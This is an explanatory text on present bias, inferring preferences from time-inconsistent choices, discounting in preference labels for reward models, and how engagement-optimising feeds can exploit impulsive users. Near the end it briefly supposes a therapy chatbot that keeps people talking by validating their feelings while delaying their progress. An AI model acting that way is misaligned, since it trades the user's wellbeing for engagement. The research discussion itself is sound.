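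Optimism may be another reason for the low demand for commitment devices. In an experiment, the economist Matthew Gibson examined how people responded to information about their own past choices, and concluded that present bias could not be the only cause of their inconsistency. The results were consistent with optimism. People who are too optimistic about how their plans will turn out see little need for a commitment device, and a reminder of how earlier plans turned out might help them more.

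### The average size of the bias

In a companion experiment, the Berkeley participants also divided cash between dates. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.974, which indicates almost no present bias. One explanation is that people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone with savings or a credit card can eat out tonight whether the $100 comes today or next month, but can't borrow an hour of finished work.

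Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In all the studies, participants divided a budget of money or work between two dates. The average β was 0.98 or 0.99 for money, depending on the statistical method, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort.

Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers had published results showing present bias more readily than results showing none. Two ways of correcting for this gave average β values for effort of 0.90 and 0.93. A third gave 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. The effort figures rest on only 24 estimates from nine studies, so it is unclear which correction to trust.

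A larger meta-analysis, Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025), covered 86 studies and found stronger bias. It estimated β at 0.94 for money after correcting for selective reporting (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). For non-monetary rewards, it estimated β at 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86) and found no evidence of selective reporting. Bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for rewards that people consume, such as food.

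These averages are much closer to 1 than the 0.5 in the gym example, and the difference affects how often reversals should occur. The table shows the range of final benefits from exercise for which a naive agent with δ = 1 buys the membership and then goes home. Below this range the agent doesn't buy, and above it the agent exercises.

| β | Benefits for which the agent buys but doesn't exercise |
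|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 to 32 |
| 0.75 | 17.3 to 21.3 |
| 0.9 | 17.1 to 17.8 |

At a β of 0.9, present bias changes the outcome only when exercising is barely worth the effort. If the same holds for chatbot answers, a bias of this size would leave most labels unchanged. The labels it did reverse would mostly come from close comparisons, where Wu found that reversed labels did the most damage. A minority of people may also have a much stronger bias than the average.

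### Other explanations for a reversal

People may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow because they doubt that tomorrow's payment will arrive. Suppose a person thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the experimenter won't pay any delayed reward. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $93.50 to them, and they take the $100. When both payments are 30 days away, they carry the same risk, so the person chooses the larger. In a single session, this person makes the same choices as someone with a β of 0.85. But if the experimenter returns on day 30 with the money, the person may now trust them and still choose the $110.

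Certainty may also attract people for its own sake. Augenblick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a certain early payment to a later one with an 80 per cent chance of arriving. People became more patient when the chances were 50 per cent for the early payment and 40 per cent for the later one, although the later payment was still 80 per cent as likely as the early one. Since only immediate rewards are normally certain, a preference for certainty can look like present bias.

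Transaction costs can have a similar effect. A person might take cash now to avoid another trip to the laboratory. Researchers have tried to remove this difference by slightly delaying the earliest payments, but *How Soon is Now?* points out that these short delays may have hidden real present bias for money. Imai and colleagues found some support for this, as estimated bias was stronger when researchers handed over the "immediate" payment before the session ended than when they promised it by the end of the day. Imai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias.

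Some experiments on impatience don't separate the length of a delay from how soon it starts. They compare a short wait from today with a long wait from today, and find that people demand a higher rate of return for the short one. Hyperbolic discounting would produce this result, but so would subadditive discounting, described by the psychologist Daniel Read in 2001, in which people discount more over a period when they consider it in short pieces. A subadditive discounter might demand an extra $10 to wait one month for $100, but much less than $120 to wait a year. They would also demand $10 to wait from month 11 to month 12, whereas a hyperbolic discounter would demand less because that month is far away. Experimenters can distinguish the two by keeping the length of the wait fixed and varying when it starts, as in the $100 and $110 example.

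Finally, a person's circumstances may change between the plan and the choice. Someone who planned to wait for the $110 might take the $100 because their car has broken down. Like the rater who learned that the full solution contained an error, they have a good reason to change their mind.

### Asking again when the date arrives

In many experiments on present bias, researchers question people only once. They ask people to choose between a payment now and one later, and between a similar pair of payments that starts later. They then assume that anyone whose answers differ would abandon their plan when the time came. Halevy (2015) tested this assumption in *Time Consistency* by questioning the same people again.

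Halevy's main experiment involved first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. In the same session they made the same choices between payments in week 4 and payments in week 5. They chose again in week 4, when the earlier payment had become immediate. The students attended weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. Before making their own first choices, most of the students he analysed had also seen some classmates receive their money, which gave them reason to trust the experimenter.

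For each question, Halevy recorded the amount at which a student became willing to wait the extra week. Comparing these amounts tests three properties.

| Property | The two answers that should match |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | In week 0: payment now or in a week, and payment in week 4 or week 5 |
| Time consistency | Payment in week 4 or week 5, asked in week 0 and again in week 4 |
| Time invariance | Payment now or in a week, asked in week 0 and again in week 4 |

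Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The usual single-session experiment tests only stationarity, so its conclusions about time consistency depend on assuming time invariance.

People can have good reasons for violating stationarity. A tenant whose rent is due on day 30 might prefer $100 that day to $110 the day after, even though they would wait a day for the extra $10 at other times. Their preference stays the same when day 30 arrives, so they are time-consistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal, while stationarity has none.

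Among the 117 students in Halevy's main analysis, the single-session test poorly predicted who would later change their answer. In week 4, 25 of the 66 who had passed the test changed their answer, while 15 of the 51 who had failed it kept to their plan. Only three students followed the textbook pattern exactly: they were less patient about immediate payments in week 0, and just as impatient about immediate payments in week 4.

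Overall, 48 per cent of the students were time-consistent, or almost 60 per cent if a difference of $1 counts as no change. Of the 61 who changed their answers, 37 became less patient, which is too close to half to show a clear bias towards the present. Halevy had not told another 59 students that they would be choosing again, and their results were similar.

Some of the changes may reflect a shortage of cash. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, even when waiting a week would have paid $110. They included 18 of the 37 students who became less patient. Of the students who remain when these 25 are excluded, 55 per cent were time-consistent. But a strongly present-biased person would also take the cash every time, so excluding these students may remove the people the model describes best.

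Halevy's results concern money, for which the meta-analyses find little bias, and they don't rule out stronger bias for food or effort. He is sceptical of the effort results too, because the participants in *Working Over Time* first divided their work in the laboratory and later did so online. The change of surroundings, rather than the change in timing, could have affected their choices.

Asking a person twice can show whether they changed their mind, but not which answer was the mistake. People often assume they will feel later as they do now, which economists call projection bias. Read and van Leeuwen found that people who were hungry in the late afternoon chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who had just had lunch, even when both groups would receive the snack at the same time of day. Augenblick and colleagues tried to control for this bias by having participants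 complete the same minimum number of tasks before each decision, so they would be about equally tired.

Outside such experiments, people often plan demanding work when they are rested. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) argues that they may then promise too much because they underestimate how tired they will be. In that case the plan was mistaken, and abandoning it can be an improvement. For example, a student who resolves on Sunday to work through every problem from hints may have underestimated how tired they would be on Thursday night.

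## Inferring what a time-inconsistent person values

A program can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows this with the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. Predicting that they will smoke tomorrow is easy, but saying what they value is harder. The paper's method, inverse planning, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with what an agent did and works out which values would explain it, whereas ordinary planning starts with the agent's values and works out what the agent should do.

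### Working backwards from choices

Suppose an observer has seen the student make three choices. On two evenings before a deadline, the student took the full solution. Once, a week before a deadline, the student told the chatbot to give only a hint when the time came. The observer wants to know whether the student values the solution or the hint more.

The observer first needs a model of how people choose. A common one is noisy rationality, in which a person usually picks the more valuable option but sometimes errs. For two options, this model gives the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model.

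The next step is to list candidate values. Say the solution is worth 4 to the student at the deadline, and the hint is worth either 6 or 2 at a later exam. If the hint is worth 6, the gap is 2, and the student would choose the hint 88.1 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing two solutions and one hint is then 0.119 × 0.119 × 0.881, or 1.3 per cent. If the hint is worth 2, the chance of seeing the same choices is 9.2 per cent.

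Finally, the observer updates the probability of each candidate. If both seemed equally probable at first, each one's new probability is its likelihood divided by the sum of the two likelihoods, so the observer is now 88 per cent sure that the student values the solution more.

That calculation left out present bias. With a β of 0.5, the hint's value counts for half on the evening before the deadline, while the solution's counts in full. A week ahead, both count for half. Including the possibility of present bias gives four candidates.

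| Value of the hint | β | Chance of taking the solution on the evening | Chance of choosing the hint a week ahead | Chance of all three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 12% | 88% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 12% | 9.2% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 95% | 27% | 24% |

If all four possibilities seemed equally likely at first, the observer now thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the hint is worth more and an 86 per cent chance that the student is present-biased. The student's choices are the same as before, but the observer's conclusion about the student's values has reversed.

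The result also depends on how error-prone the observer thinks people are. Doubling every value in the example makes errors rarer. The 55 per cent then rises to 83 per cent, because an error becomes a less likely explanation for the one choice that differs from the others.

### The donut shop and the vegetarian cafe

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that performs this calculation for an agent choosing where to eat on a small map. Each restaurant gives the agent some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a donut can be tempting from nearby even if the agent would be better off with a vegetarian meal. The candidates differ in how much the agent values each restaurant, how noisy its choices are, which places it believes are open, how steeply it discounts, if at all, and whether it is naive or sophisticated about its discounting. A naive agent heading to the vegetarian cafe expects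 to walk past a donut shop on the way, while a sophisticated one expects to give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

In one example, the agent sets off along the shortest path to the cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. An agent that had wanted donuts from the start would have gone to another branch of the donut shop, which was slightly closer. The program infers that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not so much more that it could resist them.

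The program then received data on three outings by the same agent. The agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, after a long detour around the shop. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the cafe. The detour is the strongest evidence, because an agent that preferred donuts would have no reason to avoid the shop. When Evans and colleagues removed time inconsistency from the model, the program inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

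A probability of 0.59 is fairly close to even, and it rises if the program starts with a lower estimate of noise. When 50 people judged the same three outings, 54 per cent said that the agent preferred the cafe. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, which includes an even split, and the usual formula for a sample of 50 gives a margin of about 14. The result is weak evidence that people favour the cafe explanation, but it does suggest that many of them consider more than which restaurant the agent visited most.

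Another experiment gives clearer support. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two earlier outings that suggested the agent preferred the cafe, then showed them either the naive path or the detour. People rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of the naive path, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation of the detour. But when people hadn't seen the earlier outings and weren't told that the agent was well informed, they more often gave other explanations, such as that the agent didn't know the nearer donut shop was open or that it liked the second branch better.

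All of these tests compare the program with human judges, who could share its mistakes. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a better standard.

### Different values behind the same behaviour

The observer could reach a conclusion about the student because there were only four candidates to consider. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the case where the candidates are not limited. It divides a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values.

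Collecting more data doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, the student's behaviour fits at least three strange interpretations:

- The student is perfectly rational and wanted exactly what they chose each time, which was the solution on the two evenings and the hint a week ahead.
- The student is anti-rational. They wanted the opposite each time and always pick the worse option.
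- The student is indifferent. They want nothing in particular and would choose this way whatever was at stake.

All four interpretations predict the same choices, though most people would find present bias the most believable. A helpful chatbot should do what the student asks if the student is rational, and the reverse if the student is anti-rational. If the student is indifferent, it doesn't matter what the chatbot does. If the student is present-biased, the right response depends on which of their preferences ought to count.

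Scientists often resolve such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the three strange interpretations require little more. For example, the rational interpretation adds only that the person wants whatever they do.

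A realistic account has to describe the biases in detail. For anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something, it would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the realistic account were the shortest description of someone's behaviour, a programmer could run it, see what the person does, and add a line declaring that the person wants exactly that. This strange interpretation would be almost as short. Another account of nearly the same length reverses everything the person wants and has them plan to get the opposite of what they want.

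Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange interpretations are close to the shortest possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that realistic accounts are longer. The argument against relying on simplicity doesn't depend much on this conjecture, because even if the two kinds of account were nearly equal in length, the observer would have no reason to choose the realistic one.

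They also give an example from poker, where Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if the observer assumes she would then act sensibly on her goal.

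Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning. The observer cannot learn these by observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

### Known discounting, unknown values

One such assumption is that the person discounts hyperbolically at a known rate. Skalse and Abate show that even this may not be enough. They give the observer the correct discount function, the correct type of agent and unlimited data, in the form of the exact probability of every choice in every situation. The observer then tries to work out what the person should do under exponential discounting, the only time-consistent kind.

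To see the difficulty, suppose the observer knows that the student discounts with k = 1 per day. Compared with the solution, the hint takes extra effort this evening and brings a benefit tomorrow. The student takes the hint on 27 per cent of evenings, which means that its value, as the student sees it, is 1 lower than the solution's. Since tomorrow's benefit has a weight of one half, the observer learns that

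benefit / 2 − effort = −1.

An effort of 4 and a benefit of 6 fit this equation, and so do an effort of 1.5 and a benefit of 1. To someone who doesn't discount, the hint is better than the solution by 2 in the first case and worse by 0.5 in the second. Watching another ten thousand evenings wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both predict the same 27 per cent.

The same ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the student's own weights when giving advice, because the hint then comes out worse by 1 for every pair of numbers that fits the equation. It causes trouble when the observer learns the numbers under one set of weights and gives advice under another.

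Skalse and Abate prove two general results of this kind. Their Theorem 8 applies to any two discount functions that differ at some delay that can occur. For any such pair, there is an environment in which every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. If the first function isn't exponential, the counterpart can also have a different best policy from the original reward function under exponential discounting. So even perfect knowledge of a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour can leave the best time-consistent policy undetermined.

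Theorem 8 might apply only to unusual environments. Theorem 9 covers nearly all environments, requiring little more than that the agent's actions affect what happens next. But it also requires the two discount functions to give different weights to a delay of one step. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, that weight is 0.5, so the theorem excludes only the exponential discounter who also halves a reward's value with each day of delay. That person would be short-sighted, valuing a reward ten days away at about a thousandth of its worth.

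An observer might get around the problem by also watching choices the student makes a day in advance, when the effort has a weight of 1/2 and the benefit a weight of 1/3. The student would then choose the hint half the time if the effort is 4 and the benefit 6, but about 40 per cent of the time if they are 1.5 and 1. This works only if the hint takes the same effort and brings the same benefit regardless of when the student chose it, which is itself an assumption about what the student values. It is reasonable in this case, but the theorems don't assume it, because they allow rewards to differ between any two situations.

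The theorems also don't show that a program will settle on a wrong answer, only that there is a wrong answer that fits the data as well as the right one. They cover only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps.

### Rough knowledge of the bias

If some assumption about bias is unavoidable, we need to know how accurate it must be. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases, including several forms of short-sightedness, and had a program infer their values. Treating a biased person as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than keeping the program's initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A program that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

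Rough knowledge of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, the program did better than the noisy-rationality model when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon for someone who discounted steeply.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make a person's values easier to infer if the observer models the bias correctly. In their driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged into traffic the same way however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only a few steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about which of four possible sets of values the driver had, while watching the most far-sighted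 driver removed almost none.

The same can happen with the student. Ignoring random errors, a student without present bias takes the hint whether it is worth 6 or 20, because the solution is worth only 4. A student with a β of 0.5 takes the hint that evening only if it is worth more than 8, so an observer can tell from the choice whether it is worth 6 or 20. But the observer can't tell whether the hint is worth 2 or 6, because this student takes the solution in both cases, while the unbiased student would take the hint if it were worth 6. Chan and colleagues likewise found that biases could help or hurt depending on their strength, though all their results come from simulations in which the true bias was available.

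### Learning the bias from known goals

Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

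Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's bias rather than choose one in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, then used it to infer what that person wanted. In one version, the network first saw 7,000 tasks with known goals, then inferred the goals in 1,000 others. In the other version, which had no known goals, the network started as an imitation of a perfect planner, and training then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

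The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward a planner obtained when it pursued the inferred goals. The last row is the average across 12 kinds of simulated people, including some who were over- or underconfident.

| Simulated person | Assumed perfect | Assumed noisily rational | Bias learned from known goals | Bias learned from a near-perfect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
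| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| Naive, with random errors | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Sophisticated, with random errors | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% |
| All 12 kinds | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Known goals helped most with time-inconsistent people who also made random errors. Without known goals, learning these people's bias did no better than assuming noisy rationality if they were naive, and only slightly better if they were sophisticated.

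The neural network also introduced errors. For a perfect planner, Shah and colleagues recovered 98 per cent of the possible reward with an exact calculation but only about 87 per cent with the network. The exact calculation recovered 96 per cent for naive people who made no random errors, although it wrongly treated them as perfect. This mistake did little harm because a planner that could identify the best square on the map could go there and stay. When random errors were added, the same calculation recovered only 48 per cent.

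Outside a simulation, someone has to specify the known goals, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The method also assumes that people have the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and the meta-analyses of present bias give reason to doubt it because they found stronger bias for effort than for money. A chatbot that inferred a student's present bias from their spending might underestimate it for homework.

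### Asking the person

An observer can also ask the student what they value and include the answer in the calculation. Suppose the student says, a week before the deadline, "I'd rather learn this than just get it done." If students who value the hint more are three times as likely to say this as students who value the solution more, the observer's probability that the student values the hint more rises from 55 per cent to 78 per cent.

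The figure of three depends on an assumption about how honest people are and how well they know themselves. Some students would say it to make a good impression. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions. A statement is useful evidence, but like a choice, it needs its own model of error and bias.

### Discounting in preference labels

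Preference labels raise the same problem, because a rater may discount the future consequences of the outputs they compare. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examined what such comparisons reveal about discounting. The usual model assumes that raters prefer the stretch of behaviour with the larger total reward. With discounting, the total is

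r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ is the weight that remains after each further step.

Language-model training usually treats a whole answer as a single step, so only r₀ remains in the formula. Without γ, every discount rate fits the labels equally well. If the student compares the hint with the solution that evening, the reward model learns a gap of −1, but not how much of the gap comes from the effort and how much from discounting tomorrow's benefit.

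Knox and colleagues propose that raters are instead judging how far each piece of behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions, which they call regret. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Adding up the rewards so far favours the first car, since only the second has lost anything, but regret favours the second because it includes the crash that is about to happen. The regret model fitted human labels from a delivery game better than the usual model did.

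Regret includes the discounted future, so the discount factor γ affects even comparisons of single steps. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels from a rater who follows the regret model contain enough information to recover the best behaviour, even if γ is unknown. But the proof assumes that the rater discounts exponentially and can recognise good decisions, so it does not cover a present-biased rater.

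In an appendix, Knox and colleagues suggest that training would probably work best with the rater's own discounting. They note that nobody can observe a person's discounting directly and that people don't usually discount exponentially. They recommend trying hyperbolic discounting, which programs can approximate by combining several exponential curves. They call their advice speculative and say the subject still lacks a rigorous treatment.

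*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea of regret to language models' step-by-step reasoning. It argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue. They may therefore prefer a fragment that has achieved nothing yet if they expect it to succeed, and their preference can reverse if they expect it to go wrong. This effect is different from discounting, which concerns how much weight a rater gives the future rather than which future they imagine.

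*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to choose, so that the data indicate how strong a preference is as well as which option they prefer. It uses a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so a quick choice indicates a strong preference and a slow one a weak preference. For a present-biased student, though, response time would measure the preference they have at that moment. If they click on the full solution within a second on the evening before the deadline, the speed shows how much they want it that evening, but not whether they would have chosen the hint a week earlier.

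## What engagement data shows when people act against their own goals

Recommender systems choose what appears in a social media feed or a video queue. The companies that run them seldom ask anyone to compare two items. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes their usual aim as maximising engagement, such as clicks, shares and likes. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet, reposting it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

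Developers who train on engagement data treat a click as a preference label, taking it to mean that the person wanted this item more than whatever they passed over. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from behaviour and "stated preferences" for those people report when asked.

People's engagement can differ from what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes the host will move the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

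### A feed with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turned this story into a model of a feed. They assume that the company wants only to make its users better off, so any harm in the model comes from the company misreading its users' behaviour rather than pursuing advertising revenue.

A user with two selves, one reflective and one impulsive, views items one after another. The reflective self gains an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. The impulsive self can't plan, and each item hooks it with probability p. When that happens, the user goes on to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise, the reflective self can choose to leave. For each item viewed, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

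On average, the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self foresees the extra items and doesn't open the app if the net value is negative. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare, which is a moral choice as well as a modelling one.

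Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The reflective self stays interested for five items and gains 0.5 from each, or 2.5 in all. If p is 0.5, the impulsive self adds one more item, which reduces the total by 1. The session then lasts six items and has a net value of 1.5. The table compares this feed with three alternatives.

| Feed | p | q | Average session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 1.5 |
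| Harder to stop | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.3 items | 0.2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.84 | 7.3 items | 2.1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.75 | 0.8 | User stays away (a visit would last 8 items) | 0 (a visit would be worth −0.5) |

A company that measures only session length can't tell whether a feed has become harder to stop using or stays interesting for longer. Both changes lengthen the average session to 7.3 items, but the first nearly eliminates the user's gain and the second increases it by about 40 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem, in which different values and biases produce the same behaviour.

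If the company keeps making the feed harder to stop, sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.71, when they last 7.5 items and their net value to the user is zero. Any further increase drives the user away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net gain. The company's records would show a long period of growth, followed by people abruptly quitting.

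Real users may not quit so quickly. Someone who believes p is 0.6 when it is actually 0.75 expects each visit to be worth 1, but it is worth −0.5. They will keep coming back until they notice the mistake, and the company will record eight items per visit from a person the feed makes worse off.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

Engagement is a reasonable guide to welfare when little of the content keeps people scrolling on impulse and all of it has about the same value to them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that under these conditions, the feed with the longest sessions is also close to the best one for users. People then stay longer mainly because they are still interested.

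The condition about equal value matters even for someone with perfect self-control. Suppose p is 0 and a company replaces a short instructional video with a long series. The average value of an item falls from 1.5 to 1.2, but q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 because the viewer needs more items to learn the same thing. The session doubles from five items to ten, but its net value falls from 2.5 to 2. The viewer chooses to continue at every step but would have preferred the short version.

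Content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for them. Suppose v = 1.5 + p, while q stays at 0.8. Making the feed more compelling then benefits the user until p is about 0.55, when a visit is worth 4. Beyond that, sessions continue to lengthen but their value falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.87 and the session lasts almost 12 items. A company could correctly find that engagement and satisfaction rise together, then make the feed too compelling because it assumes they always will.

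Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out which situation it is in, including surveying users after their sessions. If p is larger than q, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and if q is larger, it eventually rises. But this test can miss a serious problem. In the feed with p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, very long sessions are satisfying on average because people who stay that long were usually interested for most of the time, but the average visit is worth only 0.2. Comparing average satisfaction between two versions of the feed would reveal the decline from 1.5 to 0.2.

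The number of people who visit is also informative. Suppose W is 1.1 for users who have better things to do and 0.9 for the rest. When p is 0.5, both groups gain from visiting. When p rises to 0.7, the busier users leave and the others stay for longer sessions. A company that looks only at session data will see an improvement, although it has lost part of its audience.

Changes to the interface can provide further clues. A suggested break gives people a chance to reflect and leave, so if many leave right after one, they were probably staying on impulse. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

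Offering more options can also leave users worse off. If each of ten thumbnails has a 10 per cent chance of tempting a user's impulsive self, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the number of options that maximises engagement is usually higher than the number that is best for the user, though they give an example where it is lower.

### What it takes to teach the algorithm

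A user who dislikes what a feed has become could try to correct it, instead of quitting, by refusing the items they want to see less of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. In its model, the user's reflective self decides whether to start on an item, and their impulsive self determines how long they continue. The algorithm maximises engagement and updates its estimate of what the user wants from the session after each acceptance or refusal.

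One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm selection is worth 5 to them and one by the singer is worth 4. After accepting a selection, they let the service play an average of 4 songs if it is calm and 10 if it is by the singer. If they accept everything, the service will offer the singer, because it benefits more from 10 songs than from 4. To make calm music more profitable for the service, they must accept the singer's selections less than 40 per cent of the time.

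What the worker gives up by doing this depends on what other listeners want. If enough of them share the worker's preference and would refuse the singer, the service starts with calm music. If most listeners want the singer, the service starts with the singer for everyone, and the worker has to refuse the first selection, giving up 4 now to gain an extra 1 on each later selection.

Let γ be the weight that the worker gives to the next selection relative to the current one. Accepting the singer every time is worth 4/(1 − γ). Refusing once and then getting calm music is worth 5γ/(1 − γ), which is more only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses γ as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) selections, so the worker must look more than five selections ahead. In general, the horizon has to exceed

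value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item).

The worker has to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. If the singer were worth 4.9, the worker would have to look 50 selections ahead, but if the singer were worth only 1, two would be enough. A worker with too short a horizon accepts every time and keeps losing a little on each selection. Their record of acceptances looks the same as that of someone who wants the singer.

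A button for showing disinterest would help, even if it were slightly annoying to use. Suppose pressing it lowers the worker's payoff by 0.1. They can press it to reveal what they want while still accepting the singer just under 40 per cent of the time, which gives them about 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 instead of nothing. The horizon they need falls from 5 selections to 3.5. The benefit shrinks as the button becomes more annoying, and it disappears if pressing it lowers the payoff by 1.6.

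Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Real users may find it harder to teach the algorithm what they want, particularly if they don't realise that it learns from their refusals. The model could also apply to a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings but delays their progress. The user would have to give up some comfort now to teach the chatbot to be more useful later.

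### Self-control and social media use

These models show that people could spend more time on a platform than they want to, but not how often they do. In *Digital Addiction* (2021, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used a randomised experiment to estimate this extra time. The experiment took place in 2020 and, according to a later policy brief by Allcott and colleagues, involved about 2,000 American adults and six major platforms. One intervention temporarily paid people to use social media less, and the other let them limit their own future screen time.

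The limits acted as a commitment device and substantially reduced use, a sign that many people had been spending more time on social media than they wanted. The effects of the payments lasted after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues found evidence that people give too little thought to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Such users are therefore less likely than those in Kleinberg and colleagues' model to quit as soon as a platform stops being worthwhile.

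Allcott and colleagues used an economic model of habits and self-control to estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. The estimate depends on the model as well as the data. Their June 2026 policy brief gives a similar figure, about one-third, but it relies on the same 2020 experiment and is not a new measurement of today's feeds.

For comparison, in the worked example, the items that the reflective self doesn't want make up 17 per cent of the session when p is 0.5 and 32 per cent when p is 0.7. The two models define unwanted use differently, so we can't use the 31 per cent to infer p on any real platform. But the example shows that a person could want two-thirds of the time they spend on a platform and still gain almost nothing from it overall.

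### Recommending what people ideally want

If people want one thing in the moment and another on reflection, a company could train a recommender on the reflective preference. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then trained one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

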